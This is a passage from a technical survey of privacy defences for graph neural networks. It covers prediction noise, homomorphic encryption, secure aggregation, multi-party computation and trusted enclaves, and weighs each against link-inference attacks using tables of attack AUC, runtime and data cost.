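In the earlier example, the model gave Ann the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Ben (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which have a correlation distance of 0.03. With θ = 0.4, the defence could change Ann's to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The distance would rise to 0.26, and Ann's predicted class would still be the first.

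Noise at both ends of an edge can cancel out, so *GRID* adds noise only to a set of core nodes. It chooses them by going through the edges from the most to the least similar pair, skipping pairs that are already dissimilar enough. If neither end of an edge is in the set yet, it adds the end with the higher total similarity to its neighbours. On Pubmed, this selected 3,201 of 19,717 nodes and cut computing time from about 45,000 seconds to 6,800.

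The table shows the AUC of three attacks on a graph convolutional network with θ = 0.4. Attack 0 uses only the predictions, while Attack 6 also uses the node features and part of the graph. In the adaptive version of Attack 6, the attacker knows how many steps apart linked nodes should appear and trains on pairs at that distance as if they were linked.

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | AIDS | ENZYMES |
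|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 0, no defence | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.869 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| Attack 0, *GRID* | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.564 |
| Attack 6, no defence | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.891 |
| Attack 6, *GRID* | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.681 |
| Adaptive attack, *GRID* | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.723 | 0.715 |

The defence also weakened attacks that alter the graph or its features. LinkTeller's AUC against a graph attention network on Cora fell from 0.836 to 0.610.

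*GRID* formally guarantees that no predicted class changes, but this guarantee covers usefulness, not privacy. The evidence for privacy comes only from the attacks tested, and the adaptive attack already does better than Attack 6 on four of the five graphs. The paper acknowledges that adversaries could devise stronger attacks.

*GRID* can hide the additional similarity between linked nodes, but it deliberately leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so an adversary can still use homophily to guess edges. On Cora, guessing that nodes with the same true label are linked gives an AUC of about 0.815, which is higher than any attack in the table achieves there against *GRID*. About 85% of the predicted classes are correct, so an adversary who ignored the probabilities and applied the same rule to the predicted classes would probably also reach about 0.8.

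The method also doesn't suit the advertising example well, because calculating the noise requires both the edges and the predictions, and no company in that example has both. Repeating the calculation in each of 300 training passes would also take about 24 days on a graph like Pubmed. The method is better suited to a finished model that one company trained on its own graph.

### Encrypting or masking what clients upload

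Cryptographic methods leave the numbers intact and restrict who can read them. *FedGraph* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds homomorphic encryption into a software library for horizontal training. Each client encrypts its model update, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the total. In the FedGCN method, the clients also combine their nodes' features this way before training, so that edges between clients contribute to the model.

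The table shows what encryption cost over 100 rounds of FedGCN.

| Graph | Time, unencrypted | Time, encrypted | Data sent, unencrypted | Data sent, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.3 s | 56.1 s | 59 MB | 3,279 MB |
| Citeseer | 20.4 s | 113.1 s | 188 MB | 5,791 MB |
| Pubmed | 25.8 s | 93.2 s | 150 MB | 3,613 MB |

Training took about four to six times as long, and the clients sent between 24 and 55 times as much data. The model's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Exchanging features causes much of the extra traffic because feature matrices are often far larger than the model. Yao and colleagues reduced this traffic by compressing Cora's 1,433 features to as few as 100 random combinations, and accuracy remained stable.

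This encryption protects clients from the server, but not from each other. Suppose Ann's bank receives the sum of her neighbours' features, and only one of these neighbours is at another bank. Her bank can subtract its own customers' features from the sum to get the other person's exact features.

Secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server, typically with random masks that cancel out. Suppose two banks have the updates 3 and 5 and secretly agree on the number 100. The first adds it and sends 103, the second subtracts it and sends −95, and the server adds the two to get 8. Masked numbers can be about as short as the originals, so this method needs much less traffic than homomorphic encryption.

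Either method would prevent the server from using one bank's update to estimate what share of that bank's accounts are fraudulent. The server could still estimate the share across all the banks. With only two banks, each could also subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

In vertical training, masks work only if the top model adds the companies' representations. If it concatenates them instead, as in the advertising example, the firm needs each company's vector separately.

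### Computing on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation can hide the representations and gradients as well. It usually relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts. To share the number 5, a bank could keep 83 and give the social network −78. Neither part alone reveals anything about the 5. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own parts. To multiply them, the parties exchange values masked with random numbers prepared in advance.

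*VIRGOS* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for vertical training between a social network that has the edges and a bank that has the features. Neither company sees the other's data or any intermediate result, and the model's weights also remain split between them.

The main difficulty is multiplying the adjacency matrix A by the features X. Cora's matrix has 7.3 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying all of them wastes time, but openly skipping the zeros would reveal the edges. *VIRGOS* therefore splits the multiplication into steps whose cost depends on the number of edges:

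1. It copies each node's features onto the edges that lead from it.
2. It rearranges these copies so that those with the same destination are next to each other. The bank doesn't learn the new order.
3. It multiplies each copy by the weight of its edge.
4. It adds up the copies that arrive at each node.

The next table compares the amount of data sent in one training pass with the amount sent by two earlier systems, SecGNN and an optimised version of CoGNN. The times are for a connection of 800 megabits per second.

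| Graph | SecGNN | CoGNN, optimised | *VIRGOS* | Time, *VIRGOS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.99 GB | 0.82 GB | 0.31 GB | 4.2 s |
| Citeseer | 48.21 GB | 1.40 GB | 0.54 GB | 6.8 s |
| Pubmed | 31.74 GB | 4.33 GB | 1.26 GB | 22.9 s |

At this rate, 300 passes on Cora take 21 minutes and use 92 GB. That is practical for two companies with a small graph, but a social network with millions of users would need far more. On a connection a quarter as fast, one pass takes 13.3 seconds. The model reached 76.0% accuracy on Cora, compared with 75.7% for ordinary training.

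The guarantee assumes that both companies follow the protocol and that a third party prepares the random numbers honestly. *VIRGOS* also reveals the number of edges, which Zheng and colleagues consider tolerable. But an adversary can combine this with the number of nodes to calculate the graph's exact density.

Companies can also outsource training to cloud servers. In *Panther* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), four servers train the model on secret shares of the features and edges, and no single server can read the data or the results. Any two servers can combine their shares to recover everything, so the servers must belong to organisations that won't collude.

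SecGNN, which also runs in the cloud, hides each node's number of neighbours by padding every neighbour list to the length of the longest. In Citeseer, one node has 99 neighbours but almost 98% have fewer than ten, so most of the entries are padding. *Panther* pads each list by a random amount instead. Together with a design that reduces waiting between servers, this shortened training by 75% on average and reduced its estimated cost on Google's cloud by 55%. However, if the servers can see the length of a padded list, they learn the maximum number of neighbours that node could have.

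*CryptGNN* (2025) addresses only predictions from a trained model. Its message-passing method was faster on medium and large synthetic graphs than a secure version that uses the whole adjacency matrix.

### Sealing the edges in hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect. *Graph in the Vault* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to protect a model that runs on a customer's device, such as a recommender system that contains a company's private graph of related products.

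The enclaves they consider have only 96 MB of protected memory for programs and data, while Cora's full adjacency matrix alone takes 168 MB. Their design therefore stores only the edges that exist and splits the model in two. A large public part runs outside the enclave on a substitute graph that links nodes with similar features. A small private part inside the enclave corrects the public part's results using the real edges. Data pass only from the public part to the private part, and the enclave outputs only the predicted class.

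On Cora, the public part alone is 60.2% accurate and the complete system 78.8%, compared with 80.4% for an unprotected model. Ding, Xu and colleagues report that the enclave adds little computing time and that link attacks on the data outside it revealed no private edges. This is expected, because the public part never uses the real edges, so an adversary can only guess them from features.

The real edges affect the output classes, which the tests on data outside the enclave don't cover. The threat model also excludes side channels, such as memory access patterns that an observer outside the enclave can measure.

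In joint training, the advertising firm could run its top model in an enclave so that its staff never see the social network's representations. The social network would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### Hidden computations and visible results

Cryptographic protocols and enclaves hide a computation, but they don't stop people from drawing inferences from its permitted results. Suppose the companies in the advertising example train entirely on secret shares. The firm no longer sees the social network's representations, and the shop no longer receives gradients, so neither can compare them. But the firm still needs predictions, and if it gets all the probabilities, it can compare them as before. Qiu and colleagues' approximation attack uses predictions to estimate representations that the adversary can't read.

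Zheng and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover leaks through results, and they suggest adding differential privacy. Differential privacy complements encryption because encryption limits who sees a number, while differential privacy limits how much that number depends on one edge.

Encryption also doesn't stop a party from supplying false data. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, a hospital falsifies a patient's label and watches how the model's output for another patient changes. This attack still works under encryption if the protocol accepts the false label and gives the hospital the new output.

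The companies therefore have to decide which results each should receive. In ordinary split learning, the shop ends up with a trained bottom model, which it can use to infer labels. If the weights remain split, as in *VIRGOS*, the shop has no such model. The firm could also receive only the most likely class for each person, although this gives limited protection.

| Defence | Channel it closes or narrows | What remains open |
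|---|---|---|
| Noise in the edges | Single edges, in everything computed from the altered graph | Guesses from labels and features |
| Noise during message passing | Single edges in the representations, if the noise is enough for all training passes together | Guesses from labels and features |
| Label perturbation | Labels in the gradients that passive parties receive | The social network's representations, and the shop's own features |
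| Earlier cut layer | Labels in a passive party's trained bottom model | Gradients, and the social network's representations |
| *GRID* | Unusual similarity between linked nodes' predictions | Predicted classes, representations and gradients |
| Homomorphic encryption of uploads | Each client's features and updates, from the server | Totals and the shared model, which clients can read |
| Secure aggregation | Each client's update, from the server | The total of all updates |
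| Multi-party computation | Representations and gradients, from all parties | Permitted results, and sometimes the number of edges |
| Trusted hardware | Edges and intermediate results inside the enclave | Released predictions, and side channels |
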